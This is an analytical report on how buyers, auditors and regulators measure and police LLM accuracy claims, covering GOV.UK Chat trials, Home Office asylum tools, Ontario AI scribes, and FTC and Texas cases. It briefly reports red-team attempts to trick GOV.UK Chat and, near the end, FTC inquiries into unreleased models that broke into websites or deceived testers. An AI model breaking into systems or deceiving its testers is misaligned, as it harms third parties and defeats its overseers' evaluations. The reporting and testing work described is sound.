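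The shop repeats the full test whenever anyone changes the model, the system prompt, the search software, the settings or the filters, and whenever it rewrites its policies or adds a product range that brings new kinds of question. Because the shop will miss some changes, staff also grade 100 recent answers each month and run a full retest if three or more are wrong. This monthly check would trigger a retest less than once in 200 months if the error rate were still 0.3 per cent, but in about seven months out of eight if it had risen to 5 per cent.

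## Trials and tests run by buyers

A buyer can run a test that outside auditors usually can't, because it has its own documents, its users' questions and staff who know the right answers. Public bodies in Britain and Canada have published results from several trials of this kind. Some compared the product's output with a correct answer and others asked users whether they were satisfied, but only the first method measures errors.

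### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it around a rented model, so GDS is both buyer and deployer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the configuration of an autumn 2025 trial version in a public register of government algorithms. DSIT's entry, *GOV.UK Chat*, lists the model as Claude Sonnet 4, with its full version number. The software searched about 100,000 pages of guidance, split into roughly 700,000 passages, and a language model checked each reply before the user saw it. The entry does not give the temperature setting, although Claude Sonnet 4 still let deployers choose one.

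The help page *About GOV.UK Chat* says the assistant "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions". Like Casetext's claim about CoCounsel, that claim depends on the model following an instruction. According to DSIT's entry, GDS asks the model to ignore its training data. Unlike Casetext, GDS warns users that the assistant can hallucinate, and each answer links to the pages it is based on.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 recruited users put 23,838 questions to a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions inside the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard GOV.UK sets for its published pages. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the earliest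 benchmark to 90 per cent. Many of the answers that fell short answered part of the question correctly.

A partly correct answer can still mislead. Public Sector Network describes a reported case in which GOV.UK Chat left a threshold out of its answer and did not ask for the information needed to tell whether the threshold applied.

The assistant also declines some questions. GDS reports that the assistant answers 88 per cent of questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent covers only the answers given, then of every 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

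GDS does not say how many answers the 90 per cent is based on, or how many of the grades came from a model. In the web pilot its staff scored 1,084 answers by hand, and in the app pilot it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. A sample of either size would give a margin of error of about 2 points, if the questions were independent and the grades correct. GDS also says that its assistant scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it does not name them or give their scores.

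The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested the assistant against hostile users more thoroughly than the other buyers here report doing. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes how colleagues from across government tried to break the system before any member of the public used it. The UK's AI Security Institute later attacked it too. During the two pilots, users tried 508 times to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that the assistant's guardrails stopped every attempt.

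Even if future attacks resembled these, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 0.6 per cent succeed. GDS could also count only the attempts it recognised. DSIT's entry accordingly says that nobody can guarantee every attack will fail.

GDS released the assistant to all users of the app in May 2026. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) attributes the decision to confidence gained from testing. The evidence supports a release with warnings and links to the sources, as GDS did, but would not support a claim that users can rely on an answer without checking it.

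The trial cannot show which setting made the assistant more accurate, because the Government Digital Service (GDS) changed many parts of the product between the first benchmark and the last. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes changes to the search, the system prompt, the filters and the handling of ambiguous questions. GDS also attributes some of the improvement to better models. Its developers tested each change against six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and consistency, and aimed to improve at least one without harming the rest. GDS can use its test sets to check a new model before switching to it, which a buyer who ran only one trial could not do.

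### What satisfied users can tell a buyer

The Government Digital Service (GDS) surveyed users early and late in the project, so readers can compare its survey results with its accuracy scores. The late 2023 figures come from GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

| Measure | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded accurate | 76% | 90% |
| Users who found the assistant useful | nearly 70% | 73% |
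| Users who were satisfied | just under 65% | 64% |

The share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half, while satisfaction hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different groups of people and the 76 per cent may not date from the same months as the first one. The app study's survey also had only 45 responses (the later percentages match 33 and 29 people), so the satisfaction figure could be off by 14 points either way.

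Still, satisfaction might not follow accuracy, because people usually ask the assistant questions they don't know the answer to, so they can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) found that some users thought its answers could not be wrong, and others believed they would notice an error. The assistant took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster replies.

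Between October and December 2024, the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) gave staff 1,000 licences to try Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. About 70 per cent went to volunteers and DBT assigned the rest at random, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Fudzilla's *UK government Copilot trial finds no productivity boost* (2025) reports that only about 300 people let DBT analyse their data. Of users, 72 per cent said they were satisfied.

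The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) report *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) drew on activity data, diaries, interviews and observed exercises as well as opinions. It found small time savings on most tasks, the largest on written work, but staff took longer to schedule meetings or generate images with Copilot than without it. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) quotes the evaluation as saying it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". The evaluation was meant to identify which staff would benefit most, but volunteers are a poor sample for that purpose because they probably expected to benefit. DBT decided to evaluate value for money further, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

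A buyer can learn from such a trial whether staff will use a product and which tasks it speeds up. The 72 per cent did not measure whether Copilot sticks to the facts, so a vendor who quotes it as evidence of that would be misusing it.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, tested two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches the ministry's information about conditions in applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026). The Home Office has not published the summarising tool's prompts.

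The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots, which ran between May and December 2024. For the first tool, specialists read every summary before any official could use it and withdrew the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Officials with the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. The Home Office then examined a sample of decisions from both groups and found them similar in quality.

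That last result is weaker than it looks because the officials worked only with summaries that a specialist had already approved. The pilot therefore could not show what happens when an official receives a faulty summary. A fair test would have included the faulty summaries, at least in simulated cases where a mistake could not harm an applicant.

The survey about this tool had 26 responses. The Home Office reports that 23 per cent of users (six people) were not fully confident in the summaries. They too had seen only the summaries that passed. A second survey got six replies, and the Home Office left it out of the analysis.

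The research note reports no specialist check of the search tool's answers. It relies on a survey of officials, in which 79 per cent of the 39 who replied were confident that the tool accurately represented the policy documents. They could open the full documents and had to do so before making a decision, so their opinion is better evidence of accuracy than that of a member of the public using GOV.UK Chat. But the survey did not record how many answers they compared with the documents.

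The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summarising tool to all caseworkers from April 2026. Its evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout. Between April and July 2026 its experts checked 203 summaries, and 22 per cent failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026). At a second stage they examined 56 summaries, and 30 failed.

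Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, divides those 30 by the original 203 and gets a failure rate of 15 per cent. That calculation is right if the second stage reviewed doubtful summaries from the first. If the 56 were a fresh random sample, the rate would be 54 per cent. The group acknowledges that it does not know exactly how the experts defined a failure.

The difference between 9 and 22 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, because a random sample of 203 would put the failure rate between roughly 16 and 28 per cent. The experts may have applied a stricter standard than those in the pilot, or the cases may have been harder. The model or its prompt may also have changed in the year and a half between the summarising tool's last test and its rollout, but outsiders can't check this.

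Open Rights Group also objects that the 203 summaries were only 0.3 per cent of the total. This is its weakest criticism, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the total it covers. A more serious problem is that nobody screened the other summaries as the specialists had in the pilot. If the sample was representative and each of the estimated 70,000 cases had a summary, a failure rate of 15 to 22 per cent would mean 10,500 to 15,400 faulty summaries in four months. A minister confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped altogether.

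The Home Office answers that people make the decisions. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament that officials cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim and must read the evidence themselves. Another ministerial answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, adds that the Cabinet Office reviewed the methods of the pilot evaluations. Reading the transcript does protect applicants from a bad summary, but the tool saved time because officials spent less time on the transcript. The more the ministry relies on careful reading as a safeguard, the less time it can expect to save.

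An official inspector is considering whether to investigate. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). To be comparable with the pilot, the new evaluations would have to state the model version, the definition of a failure and how the experts chose the summaries.

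### Ontario's AI note writers

In Ontario, the buyer's own test found errors, but its scoring rules gave them almost no weight. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. Health care providers would buy from vendors on the list. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* dates the arrangement from April 2025 to April 2028.

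The AI notetakers processed two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and clinicians compared the notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). All 20 approved vendors' products made mistakes, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

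| Fault in the notes | Vendors affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| Information recorded wrongly | 12 |
| Key details missing | 17 |

Two conversations are far too few to estimate any vendor's error rate or rank the 20 products, but they can refute a claim that a scribe never makes mistakes. Omissions affected nearly twice as many vendors as fabrications did.

The accuracy of the notes counted for 4 per cent of a vendor's score and a presence in Ontario for up to 30 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Unless a separate minimum applied, a vendor with no marks for accuracy could still have scored 96 out of 100. The agency could have avoided this by excluding products that made more than a set number of serious errors, then using the other criteria to choose among the rest.

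In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, a group of Ontario doctors who use scribes saw Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' self-reported information, which nobody independently verified, as a bigger problem than the hallucinations that made headlines. That reliance matters more if the agency's own test barely affected the score, because vendors' descriptions of their products then had more influence on the result.

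Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, defended the programme in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He pointed out that the test covered products from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The test's age is a fair objection to the figures, but it applies equally to the approvals, which rest on the same test. Unless Supply Ontario tests again, doctors choosing from its list in early 2028 will be relying on results about four years old.

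The auditor found that the software was not required to make doctors confirm they had checked the notes, and recommended making this mandatory. The minister replied that doctors still make the final decisions about prescriptions (CP24, 2026). A doctor making that decision may catch a wrong dose, but one who reads the notes months later won't have the recorded conversation in mind to compare them with and is unlikely to notice that something is missing.

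### What buyers can demand

US federal agencies have rules about what to ask a vendor before they buy an LLM. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum dated 11 December 2025, applies to any LLM an agency buys, except for national security systems. It implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, but one of its two principles also requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

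Every new request for bids must include contract terms on both principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, before any extension. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued instructions to its buyers in May. The memorandum separates information agencies must request from information they may request if they decide they need it.

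| Information from the vendor | Status | What it can show about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Required | Which uses the model maker considers inappropriate |
| Model, system or data card | Required | Known risks and benchmark scores, often for the model alone |
| Guides for users | Required | How the vendor expects people to use and check the product |
| A way to report bad outputs | Required | Errors that users notice |
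| System prompts and measures that affect factual accuracy | Optional | How the product is set up |
| Accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions | Optional | Error rates on the vendor's chosen questions |
| Filters, prompts or training that a reseller has added | Optional | How the product differs from the model maker's version |

The optional items would help a buyer check many configuration claims. An agency could ask for the instruction behind "answers only from your documents" and learn what the model should do when the documents contain no answer. The list does not mention temperature, though an agency could ask for it as part of the configuration. The answers an agency gets may also be incomplete. According to the memorandum, agencies that buy through a reseller depend on the model maker's willingness to cooperate.

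None of the four required items is an error rate for the finished product, so a vendor could supply them all without ever testing its search software or filters on questions like the agency's. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids agencies to run such a test themselves. Agencies may use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if the request for bids says so, and should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features.

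The memorandum also directs agencies to make the relevant terms material to payment, so that they can end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct identified violations. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor who corrected each reported falsehood could probably keep the contract, however many falsehoods users found. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

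In Britain, the public register that lists GOV.UK Chat could give buyers and outsiders similar information. GOV.UK Chat's entry shows that a department can publish the exact model version, a description of the filters and the testing methods while a product is in use. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has not listed the asylum tools on the register or made their use comply with the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on using AI safely and effectively. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook.

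A buyer who wants a maximum error rate in the contract therefore has to put it there. For the scribes, Supply Ontario could have required each vendor to process several hundred simulated consultations, set a limit for serious errors and omissions, and reserved the right to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. Simulated patients cost money, but the province could have run the test once for all its health care providers, most of which could not afford to do it alone.

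## Consumer protection cases and what they required

Large buyers can negotiate an error limit into their contracts, but small firms and individuals usually have to accept the vendor's terms. Laws against misleading advertising give these customers some protection. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general have acted against several AI vendors, including one that advertised a hallucination rate and one that advertised an accuracy rate.

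### When an advertisement is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces the three-part test for deception to 1984. Under this test, a practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it could affect the consumer's decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the claim deceived anyone, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. Good faith is not a defence either. A vendor that advertises a low temperature because its configuration file shows one could therefore be making a deceptive claim if the model ignores the setting.

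The "reasonable consumer" is a typical member of an advertisement's target audience. For a legal research tool, that is a lawyer. Although LawNext's headline writer apparently missed the word "linked" in "hallucination-free linked legal citations", LexisNexis could argue that a lawyer would notice it.

An express claim states something outright, such as "98% accuracy". An implied claim is a message that consumers infer from an advertisement. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, explains that the FTC can rely on its own reading of an advertisement to find an implied claim only if the claim is reasonably clear. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but it makes that presumption for only some implied claims.

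"Runs at a temperature of 0.2" expressly describes only a setting. Some buyers may think it implies accurate answers, but the FTC would probably need a survey to show that. SiteSpeak's recommendation of a low temperature "for consistent, factual responses" expressly links the setting to accuracy, so the main dispute would be whether the claim is true.

Puffery is exaggerated praise that nobody could prove false and that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Sayyed gives "Like an expert in your pocket" as an example. "Sticks to the facts" might pass as puffery on a billboard, but it looks much more like a statement of fact beside a description of how the assistant answers only from the buyer's documents.

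Small print does not correct a misleading headline, so disclaimers that might defeat a buyer's warranty claim give a vendor much less protection against the FTC.

### Evidence before the claim

Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a duty known as substantiation. An advertiser who claims that tests prove a figure must have those tests. To decide how much evidence other claims need, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect. A claim about hospital software needs stronger support than one about a shop's chatbot.

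A vendor can break this rule with a true claim. Suppose the kitchen shop's vendor grades 100 answers, finds no errors and advertises an error rate under 1 per cent. That result supports only a claim of under about 3 per cent. If a much larger test later shows a true rate of 0.4 per cent, the vendor can advertise "under 1 per cent" from then on, but it still broke the rule by making the claim before it had adequate evidence.

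The rule also makes enforcement easier, because the FTC can win by showing that the evidence was missing, without measuring how often the product goes wrong. Buyers may therefore learn nothing about the product's error rate from a successful case.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. At least four large Texas hospitals gave it their patients' data in real time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a critical hallucination rate below 0.001 per cent and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

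Pieces had recently announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate was per summary, no more than about 54 of those 5.4 million should have contained a severe hallucination. To support that claim, a tester would have to grade about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination.

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with the company under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Paxton's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The office did not publish its own rate.

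Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, and paid no penalty. In a statement reproduced in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to Pieces, the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under a severity scale it had spent several years building because the industry had none.

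Error rates are hard to compare without a common scale. In the orthodontic audit, the error rate for the same 500 answers ranged from 11 to 90 per cent, depending on the definition used. If every vendor defines "severe" differently, a hospital can't interpret a vendor's rate without that vendor's definition. Supplying the definition is the main thing the agreement requires. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, a law firm's summary, describes the duties in detail.

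| Subject | What Pieces agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Advertised metrics | Define the metric and explain how the company calculates it, clearly and conspicuously, in the marketing itself |
| Alternative to that disclosure | Hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim |
| Accuracy and testing | Make no misrepresentations about accuracy, testing methods, monitoring or the meaning of its metrics |
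| Endorsements | Disclose any financial arrangement with the people who endorse the product |
| Data and purpose | Document the types of data and models used in training, and explain what the product is for |
| Limitations | Disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk that a wrong output injures a patient |
| Misuse | Describe misuses that make errors or harm more likely, and tell users how to avoid them |

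A hospital that reads a proper account of the calculation can check whether the vendor graded enough summaries and whether "per 100,000" refers to summaries, sentences or something else. The auditor option could leave the hospital with less information, because Pieces could then advertise the rate without the definition. An audit would still be more useful than an unexplained number, provided the auditor tested a large enough sample.

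The agreement sets no maximum error rate and no minimum amount of testing. Pieces could comply while selling a product that makes many severe errors, as long as it described them honestly. The duties last five years, and Pieces said the state could release it after one year on request.

### Workado and the 98 per cent detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. Its customers were mainly marketers, advertisers, students and other writers. Although the tool classified text instead of answering questions as an assistant does, any vendor building on somebody else's model could make Workado's mistake.

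According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado claimed on its website from November 2022 or earlier until about June 2024 that its product was 98 or 98.3 per cent accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said the model was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. Workado had not trained the model. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and released it for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other AI programs.

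The students tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published all the results. Workado took its 98.3 per cent figure from the academic test. On non-academic text, which was what its customers mostly submitted, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts. Workado ran no tests of its own on marketing copy.

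The FTC later changed the meaning of these results by shortening them. Its April 2025 announcement gave 53 per cent as the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" (FTC), but the complaint gives that figure only for AI-written text. Given 1,000 non-academic texts, half written by people and half by AI, the detector would catch 266 of the 500 AI texts and miss 234. If its overall accuracy on the same set were 74.5 per cent, it would classify 745 texts correctly, so it would pass 479 of the 500 human texts and wrongly flag 21.

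That calculation assumes an even split and that both figures come from the same test. If it is roughly right, the detector wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of human-written texts as AI. A teacher worried about accusing an innocent student needs that figure, while a publisher trying to keep out AI text needs the 53 per cent figure. Neither would learn enough from "98 per cent accurate" or from the FTC's summary.

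Workado's claim was unjustified on any reading. The company advertised a result for one kind of text as if it applied to another, and the correct figures were in the same set of published results. The vendor of a support assistant would be doing much the same if it advertised a model maker's score on general knowledge questions as the assistant's accuracy on questions about a shop's returns policy.

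### What the Workado order requires

The FTC finalized its order in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. Qualified people must produce the evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, so an old test might not support a new advertisement.

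The order leaves the number of tests to the standards of the field but is more specific about records. Most of those records would be just as useful for judging a claim about an assistant.

| Record Workado must keep | Equivalent for the kitchen shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Test procedures and the reasons for the chosen metrics | How the vendor defined a wrong answer and counted refusals |
| The test data and where they came from | The questions, and whether real customers asked them |
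| Steps to keep training data out of the test | Proof that developers did not adjust the system prompt using the test questions |
| Why the test data suit the expected uses | A comparison of the test questions with the shop's own |
| Statistical analyses, including counts of each kind of error | Separate counts of false statements, inventions and needless refusals |
| Evidence that contradicts the claim, including complaints | Failed tests and customers' reports of wrong answers |

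The last row matters because a vendor could run ten tests and advertise only the best result. If Workado did this, the order would require it to keep the other nine results too, and the FTC could demand to see them.

Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC for several years. The order lasts 20 years but covers only products that detect AI-made content. If Workado started selling a support assistant, only the ordinary law would apply to its claims about that product. The order matters most if Workado offends again, because a company that breaks an FTC order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

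Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the draft order, describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order still refers to this provision by title but does not include it. Customers who see a new accuracy figure from Workado therefore have to trust the company or rely on the FTC to check it.

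Texas, by contrast, requires Pieces to explain its metrics in public. The Texas terms are more useful to a buyer, because a hospital can read an advertisement but can't inspect the records Workado keeps for the FTC.

### Other promises about AI products

Many of the FTC's AI cases concern promises that customers would make money, and many of those customers were businesses or people hoping to start one. Most of the FTC's AI cases are not about the accuracy of a model's answers.

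| Case | Main promise | Typical customers |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A chatbot could replace a human lawyer | Consumers and small businesses |
| Evolv Technologies | Scanners could detect weapons | Schools, stadiums and other venues |
| IntelliVision | Face recognition was accurate and free of racial and gender bias | Makers of security products |
| Air AI | Buyers would earn large sums, and could get refunds | Small businesses and entrepreneurs |
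| An online business scheme (2025) | AI would help buyers get rich | People starting a business |
| Workado | A detector was 98 per cent accurate | Marketers, students and writers |

Of these cases, DoNotPay comes closest to involving a claim about an assistant's answers. The company advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The FTC did not have to count the chatbot's legal errors to make that allegation. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, paid $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the product's limits.

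In the Air AI case, the FTC also challenged the company's claims about what its conversational product could do in customer service. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) emphasizes the exaggerated earnings claims and the refunds the company failed to pay. Such cases may be common partly because lost money is easier to document than wrong answers.

In 2024, the FTC alleged that customer reviews generated by Rytr's writing tool contained specific details the user had never supplied. Rytr accepted an order that barred it from offering the review feature, but on 22 December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. PPC Land reports that the agency now cites this decision as evidence that it avoids burdening AI innovation unnecessarily.

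The FTC's decision to drop its Rytr order gives vendors little reason to be less careful about accuracy claims. The Rytr complaint was about what customers might do with invented text, whereas the Workado complaint was about what the vendor had promised. The FTC approved the final Workado order 3-0 only four months before it dropped the Rytr order.

### What a settlement proves

A settlement is good evidence of which claims a regulator will challenge. Pieces and Workado had both advertised precise figures, and each regulator asked what evidence supported them. A vendor that plans to advertise "99 per cent accurate" should expect the same question and have a test that matches how its customers use the product. Vaguer claims may attract less attention, which gives cautious vendors a perverse incentive to publish no figure.

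A settlement is poor evidence of how often a product fails. Neither company admitted the allegations, and no court examined the evidence. To issue its complaint, the FTC needed only "reason to believe" that Workado had broken the law. Even the Workado test results describe the students' model and not necessarily the finished tool. The Pieces agreement is consistent with a severe hallucination rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200,000. A hospital that rejected Pieces because of the settlement and chose a competitor that had never advertised a rate might get a worse product.

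Regulators bring only a few cases in a very large market, so a vendor can't treat the absence of a case against it as approval of its advertising.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a broader theory that AI companies have promised to aim for accuracy even if they never advertised a figure. The FTC (2026) released the proposal after a 2-0 vote and invited comments until the end of the month. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the agency to issue such a statement. The order mainly addressed state laws that might require companies to alter truthful output.

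The FTC infers the promise from marketing. It cites, for example, Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes from such language that companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best possible output within technical and resource limits. It adds that consumers accept more than 90 per cent of AI output without checking it, a figure from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research.

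A company might then deceive consumers if it secretly designed its model to pursue some other objective. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes a broadly worded passage from the proposal about companies that steer outputs away from what users asked for or could reasonably expect. The company's reason would not matter, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.

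Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, hallucinations alone raise no concern under Section 5, and that the FTC attributes them to limits of technology and resources rather than to design decisions. A wrong answer from a chatbot built to give the correct returns policy does not break the inferred promise, which was only that the chatbot would try to be accurate.

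This exception would not protect a vendor that advertised "hallucination-free" answers, because that vendor has promised a result rather than an effort. The ordinary rules on express claims and substantiation would apply. The distinction between design and limitation is also less clear than the FTC suggests. Using a cheaper model, or removing a cautionary line from the system prompt because users dislike refusals, is a design decision that may produce more hallucinations.

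The general wording might also cover instructions in a configured product. If the kitchen shop's system prompt tells the assistant not to mention the fourteen-day return period for opened goods, a customer who asks about returns gets an answer designed to save the shop money. The FTC could call that undisclosed steering, although the shop might reply that customers expect its assistant to favour the shop. The FTC's examples are about ideology, such as a developer that trains a model to correct what it regards as historical injustices.

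A company could avoid liability under the proposal by disclosing its objectives, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The more a product departs from what consumers expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

### Objections from several sides

Civil liberties groups and free-market organisations both oppose the proposal, for overlapping reasons. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that it would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by having the government judge which outputs are accurate enough. They compare it to requiring newspapers either to report the truth as an agency sees it or to carry a permanent warning.

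They also argue that a company has no neutral version of a model to return to. After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training in which people decide what counts as a good answer. Every useful assistant therefore reflects its developer's choices, so the FTC can't identify steering by comparing the product with an unsteered one.

That argument is persuasive for questions about politics or history, but the groups go too far when they suggest that accuracy is an incoherent idea for an LLM's behaviour as a whole. The audits of legal research tools measured how often products correctly answered a defined set of questions, and a well-worded claim about an accuracy rate needs to cover only that. The groups accept that the FTC may act against specific false statements and police marketing claims.

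The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), which takes a free-market view, shares the FTC's worry that differing state laws will burden AI companies but objects to "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal, on free speech grounds and because the proposal conflicts with the administration's support for AI innovation.

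The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The effect depends on the system. For example, if a lending model underestimates how reliably one group repays its loans, correcting that bias makes its predictions more accurate.

Sayyed, in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, accepts more of the proposal than these groups do. He supports the rules on substantiation, motive and small print, and wants to keep the exception for hallucinations. His main objection is that the FTC interprets slogans as a promise without the surveys it would normally need. He argues that people's failure to check answers shows that they rely on AI, but not what they believe about its training. They may well expect a system to balance accuracy against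 safety, legality and tone, as the FTC partly concedes.

Sayyed also finds the proposal selective. The FTC exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits, even though a user who receives an undisclosed safety refusal also does not get what she asked for. He would apply the same test to every hidden objective and require evidence that consumers expected something else.

His suggested alternative would suit claims about configured products well. He would limit the policy to facts that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. For example, an investigator could check the claim "answers only from your documents" by comparing the product's answers with the documents, without deciding which political views are accurate.

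The proposal has little legal force so far. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since.

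### The demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and that the investigation began in the summer. An unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop* said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The source said the agency also planned to make executives testify.

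The investigation appears to focus mainly on incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively during tests. The request for marketing materials could still matter for reliability claims, because the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what their own tests showed. An earlier demand to OpenAI dealt with accuracy more directly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists requests for all of OpenAI's advertising about the accuracy of its products, its disclosures of their limitations, and its research on how well consumers understood them.

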